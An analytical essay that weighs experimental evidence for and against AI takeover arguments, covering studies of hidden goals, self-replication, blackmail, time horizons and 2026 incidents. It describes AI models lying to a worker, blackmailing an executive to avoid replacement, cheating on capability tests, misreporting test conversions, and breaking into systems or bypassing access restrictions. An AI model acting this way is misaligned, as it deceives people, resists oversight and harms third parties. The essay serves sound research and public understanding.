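In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in the programs that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Four teams tried to identify the model's goal without being told it. All succeeded except one, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

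## From test results to claims of takeover

In a takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over people or institutions against their will. They would need ability, time, a motive, access and weak opposition all at once. A model with a hidden goal of gaining influence, for example, would be harmless if it had no way to gain any. Most experiments test only one of these conditions, but researchers and journalists have often presented the results as evidence for all of them.

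### The argument link by link

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the fullest recent version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" in the title is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, built with anything like current methods.

They begin by noting that developers don't design a model's behaviour piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read its aims off those numbers. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to look for another route when it is blocked, because models that do this succeed more often. Such a model acts as if it wants things. What it wants will probably differ from what the developers intended, much as evolution selected people for leaving descendants but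 gave them a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little need for people and could use up the energy and materials they depend on.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would win, without claiming to know how. They compare the situation to a beginner's game against the chess program Stockfish, where it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make. In their account, an AI's drive to pursue goals comes mostly from practice at hard tasks, so the argument applies more to reward-trained agents than to a base model that has only learned to predict text.

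The argument has five links, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. The system is better than people at most things that matter in a conflict, including strategy, research and persuasion. Test results from mathematics and programming aren't enough here, because those fields have automatic checkers and most of the others don't.
2. It can pursue a plan for months without anyone putting it back on course. Testers would have to give it long projects in which things go wrong.
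3. It has a motive that lasts from one task to the next, whether this came from text, from rewards or from both. One alarming transcript can't show this.
4. It has access to computers, money, and people or machines that will act for it. The relevant evidence is what companies let their agents do and what agents have done without permission.
5. Everyone's defences fail and go on failing, including passwords, monitoring, the police and other AI systems.

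Evidence for the last link is the hardest to get, since people have recovered from every failure studied so far. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central problem. Engineers normally learn from accidents, they argue, but nobody would get a second try after losing to a superintelligence, and a weaker system's good behaviour doesn't show what it would do once it could win. They may be right, but their argument also means that no experiment on a current model can confirm their conclusion.

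Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on scheming, had put numbers on a similar chain in 2021. He estimated the probability of each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to the middle steps, for which there is the least evidence. If both 40% estimates were 80%, the product would be about 21%. Changing one number also means reconsidering the later ones, because a much more capable system would find it easier to get access and overcome defences.

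### GPT-4 and the hired worker

GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker about its eyesight is probably the best-known evidence for the warnings. It comes from tests that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The testers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. One task required getting past a CAPTCHA puzzle, which the worker solved for it.

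The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

The story later appeared in a *New York Times* article about how AI could destroy humanity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) lists what people usually leave out when they retell it. A researcher, not GPT-4, had suggested using TaskRabbit. The researcher also browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. The full prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anything in them encouraged the lie.

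The anecdote about GPT-4 getting a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA became famous as a sign of danger, although OpenAI reported that the versions of GPT-4 tested were ineffective at acquiring resources, copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

As far as anyone knows, GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, and it worked on a person who was already suspicious. This is still good evidence that a model from 2023 could deceive someone in a short exchange. We can infer little about a motive from it, because the lie served the task the testers had set.

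### The "red line" of self-copying

In December 2024 four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems could already copy themselves. The abstract of their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), warns that such systems might "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". The paper also points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat self-replication as one of the most serious risks to test for.

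The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, both of which anyone can download. They put each model in a harness that let it run commands on a computer and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10.

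This task was demanding for models of that time. It sometimes took more than 30 steps, and the models had to work out how their own software was structured and deal with errors. In one failed trial, the system responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down its own language model. Neither model ever refused the instruction.

The setup also removed most of what would make self-copying dangerous. The system started in a folder that held its own software and parameters, on a machine with enough processing power for two copies. In an earlier trial it had copied itself to a second computer, but the researchers had provided that one too. It didn't have to find hardware, pay for it, or keep running while somebody tried to remove it. In these trials the models copied software on request, as system administrators routinely do.

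Pan and colleagues also report a case of "shutdown avoidance", in which a copy was still running after the original had been shut down. But the researchers had added code instructing the system to copy itself, to represent what a bad actor might do. The experiment gives no reason to think that the system would have resisted shutdown without that instruction.

A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends the claim by pointing out that earlier evaluations had tested only parts of the process, while this one tested it from start to finish. That is an advantage, since a system can pass a test of each part and still fail to combine them. But the evaluation started with the files and hardware already in place, whereas the companies had worried about a system that gets these for itself.

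Perhaps the most worrying finding, and the one that needed the least interpretation, is that the models never refused an order to spread in these trials. Anyone can download them, so anyone who wants them to spread can give that order. This is a danger of misuse, and it doesn't require the model to have any motive.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, comes closer to testing a motive. The researchers had a model act as an email assistant at a fictional company and gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model with another one at five o'clock that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair, but nobody told the model to use this information.

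Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. No model blackmailed him in a control version that kept the affair in the emails but had neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The researchers acknowledged how artificial the test was. They had deliberately closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put the few important facts close together in a short set of emails, which made them hard to miss. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

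As the result spread, people stopped mentioning these limits. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96% was the share of repeated runs of one scenario, and small changes to that scenario moved the rate between 0 and 96%. A reader of the newspaper would wrongly conclude that Claude misbehaved in almost every scenario the researchers tried.

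When the researchers had Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it classified the situation as real and 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. This is evidence against the possibility that Claude had recognised a test and was harmlessly playing along, though what a model writes about its situation is an unreliable guide to the causes of its behaviour.

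Anthropic now traces the motive for the blackmail largely to internet text about evil AI, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and the researchers have moved on to subtler failures, such as an agent that alters records or mislabels a transcript.

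### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported astonishing results. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and seemed to have invented a new phrase. But she may have been signing "water" and "bird" separately, since both were in front of her, and nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

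The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been giving Nim unconscious cues. In its longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim begged for an orange over and over.

Summerfield and colleagues make four similar criticisms of research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't support. In one study they discuss, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers treated this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but we would expect the same result from a model that follows instructions.

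In another study, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have been bad moves.

They suggest keeping the structure of a test and changing its story. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, then learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would call this an existential risk. If the choice is instead between "finish the task" and "shut yourself down", headlines describe the same wavering as a machine refusing to die.

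The best reply is that a safety engineer and a psychologist need different things. If a company says that its training prevents blackmail, one run with blackmail refutes it, however contrived the story. Whether Washoe really meant "water bird" mattered because the question was about her mind, but an agent that deletes a company's records has deleted them whatever was going on inside it. The blackmail study also had a control condition, so not every criticism applies to it. (Summerfield and colleagues say themselves that some of the research is better than the rest, and that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.)

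This reply works for claims that something can happen, but not for claims about how often it happens, which an argument about motive requires.

Researchers have begun to measure how models behave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2% of the sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. These rates are far below 96%, but the agents were doing routine work, without a story written by researchers to provoke them or anything like a threatened replacement to react to.

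Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved its behaviour, and telling it a false one worsened it. This supports Summerfield and colleagues, because a model's guess about what the researchers want can change the result, as the trainers' cues did with Nim. It also counts against the assumption, common among those who warn of scheming, that models behave better when they are tested.

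### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, disputed a different step in the argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them.

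They think arguments that AI could take over treat intelligence as if it were power. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on money, tools, legal rights and other people's cooperation. Being smarter than a bank manager doesn't give someone access to the vault. So even if AI systems become very capable, people can decide how much power to give them. People can also control them with methods already used for employees and software, such as audits, limited permissions and emergency stops. An AI would also have to prove itself in many unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one.

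Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can become better than people without limit at some of the skills a takeover would need. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They argue that people don't wait for institutions to adopt AI carefully. Professionals in cautious fields such as medicine, for example, were already using chatbots on their own initiative. The companies that build AI also adopt it first, and they need no one else's permission to let agents write their code. Success in small jobs is weak evidence that a system can be trusted with a large one if it has a reason to behave well until it gets there. Narayanan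 and Kapoor consider such deception a solvable engineering problem, but nobody has solved it yet.

The disagreement is about whether agents can gain power only if people give it to them. If agents can get access that nobody meant them to have, careful decisions about permissions offer less protection than the essay suggests.

### From useful power to total power

Many arguments for the third link rely on the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. Suppose an agent can go through door A, which leads to one room, or door B, which leads to a hall with three rooms. If its preferences among the four rooms are random, its favourite is behind door B three times out of four. So for most possible goals, the best choice keeps more options open. Being switched off leaves few options, so avoiding it would be best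 for most goals.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in "What power-seeking theorems do not show" (2024) that results like this don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The theorem is about agents that make the best possible choice for a goal picked at random. Training doesn't pick goals at random, as the network that learned to add showed, and trained systems don't always make the best choice. Turner himself has warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

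In his essays on the topic, Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help with many goals.
2. Systems with those goals would actually try to get it.
3. They would try to get so much of it that humanity permanently lost control.

Nearly everyone accepts the first claim. Money helps with most human goals too, and most people try to earn some, but hardly anyone tries to own everything. Anyone arguing that AI would be different has to defend the third claim directly. Thorstad finds that writers such as Carlsmith mostly argue for the first claim and then write as if they had established the third.

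Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument doesn't depend on random goals. They argue that training for success on hard tasks produces systems that overcome obstacles, and people trying to stop such a system are one kind of obstacle. They would add that people settle for a modest amount of money because they get tired, have other interests and fear the law, and that a superintelligence might have none of these limits. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a system trained to overcome an obstacle in one task would go on to remove every possible obstacle for good.

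### How long models can work

The evidence for the second link is much better now than when these critics wrote. METR measures how long a task a model can handle by timing human experts on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. In mid-2025 the usual estimate was that this horizon doubled every seven months.

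*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 2026 update that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about one working week. The length of these tasks is reported to double around every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

A horizon of one week doesn't mean that a model can do any week of human work. It doesn't even mean that the model works for a week, because it usually gets through a task faster than a person. To see what the number implies for longer tasks, take a simple curve:

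chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length ÷ horizon)

This is close to the curve METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which gave the model a 50% chance of success on tasks of about an hour and an 80% chance on tasks of 15 minutes. The second column uses a horizon of 40 hours, and the third shows what would happen if the horizon grew tenfold.

| Length of task for a person | Horizon of 40 hours | Horizon of 400 hours |
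|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | 98% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 91% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 20% | 71% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 2% | 17% |

A system with today's horizon would almost always fail at a project that takes a person a year. If the horizon kept growing at its current pace for another year, a system would succeed about one time in six. The real curve may have a different shape at such lengths, and nobody has timed people on enough year-long tasks to check.

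The measurements are also becoming less certain. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that models cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The test of ability therefore also produced evidence of a propensity to cheat, which Yudkowsky and Soares would expect from training that rewards success.

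A program can check the results of most of the tasks. For its update, METR added some that require judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised by the results. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

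AI agents can now work for more than an hour without losing track of a task, so that limit is no longer a reason to dismiss warnings about them. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, because a system that can work for a week still has only the access it can get. The poor results on judgment also matter, because a takeover would depend on decisions that can't be checked automatically and that other people would be trying to make fail.

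### Real websites

In 2026, evidence about access and motive began to come from real systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. In these tests, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it.

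Anthropic first said that these were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and reran the model from various points in the record. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. They also admitted that they shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it had written.

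These reruns are the kind of controlled comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. In a simulated copy of part of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

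In both sets of tests, someone had told the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the model had no such instruction. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police's tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

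Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. It also reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later. The tip did no damage because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

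In other cases, Claude got around restrictions to reach data or tools it needed for its work. It ran commands on a university's server and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier incidents, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

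The false tip is probably the least relevant to takeover, though it looks the most like scheming because it is a lie to the police. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content, and it had nothing to gain. The database case matters more because Claude was doing an ordinary task, ran into a limit that a person had set, and took access that nobody had granted.

That weakens the argument from permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can decide what access to give, but these agents had more access than anyone had decided to give them, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice one of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the remedies were ordinary. Anthropic disconnected its tests from the internet, and when it tested its new tools, they blocked all the October cases.

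The cases also weaken the complaint that bad behaviour appears only in stories written to provoke it. But the objection to words like "scheming" remains, because Claude seems to have taken access to finish the task, not to gain influence beyond it. If an agent had kept the database access for some later purpose, that would be much better evidence of a lasting motive, but Anthropic reports nothing like that.

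Thorstad's gap has narrowed only for his second claim, which has support on a very small scale because agents now sometimes take power that helps with their task. The incidents don't support his third claim. Their severity has little bearing on it either way, since an agent with a narrow task and a few hours has no use for control of a country.

The records may be incomplete, because Anthropic chose what to investigate and publish, and its first search for break-ins missed the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give Claude's rate of misbehaviour, since in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system.

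### Predictions that something was impossible

People who claimed that language models could never do certain things made the opposite mistake. They often picked one failure and explained why it had to happen. Bender and Koller did this in 2020 with GPT-2's failure to do sums, and GPT-3 proved them wrong within the year.

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could correctly answer a question about this example. By then the interview might have been in a model's training data, but models also correctly answered versions with different objects. These answers don't refute LeCun's broader point that answering a question about a table differs from being able to handle one.

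Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John refuses to talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. When readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT, it explained the meaning correctly.

These examples show that an argument about what text must lack is unreliable unless someone can say exactly which information is missing, as Cheng and Cotterell did for dropped pronouns. They don't prove that everything else is possible. The newest refutations, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified in November 2026, came from systems that relied on much more than text, so they count against forecasts about AI in general but don't settle claims about text-only training.

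### Claims, evidence and missing links

| Claim | Strongest evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 could deceive people to get what it needed (2023) | It invented an excuse that satisfied a suspicious worker | A researcher chose the website and operated the browser; the lie served an assigned task |
| AI has crossed a red line by copying itself (2024) | Two models made working copies in 9 and 5 of 10 trials | The researchers gave the order, the files and the hardware |
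| Models will blackmail people to avoid replacement (2025) | 96 of 100 runs for two models, and none in the control version | Behaviour in real use, and in situations with other ways out |
| AI can work independently for a long time | A 50% time horizon of about a working week, growing tenfold a year | Reliability on projects of months, and good judgment where no program can check the result |
| AI agents break limits that people set | Break-ins during security tests, and restrictions bypassed in ordinary tasks in 2026 | A goal that lasts beyond the task |
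| Almost any goal leads an AI to seek total power | A theorem about random goals, and agents that took unauthorised access to finish a task | A reason why a trained system would want permanent control and not just enough access for its task |
| AI systems could take over | Growing ability and endurance, with some unauthorised access | A lasting motive, and defences that fail everywhere and for good |
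| People can keep AI in check by limiting its power | Slow adoption of earlier technologies; ordinary security measures blocked the October cases when tested | Evidence that the same measures would hold against a much more capable system |
| A pure language model can't do arithmetic (2020) | GPT-2 failed at "three plus five" | Refuted by GPT-3, which had also trained only on text |
| Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table (2022) | People rarely write down such obvious facts | Refuted for answering questions; handling real objects is a separate skill |
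| Language models can only repeat known mathematics | Early models made elementary mistakes and often recited their training text | Refuted by new proofs in 2026, though not for models trained on text alone |
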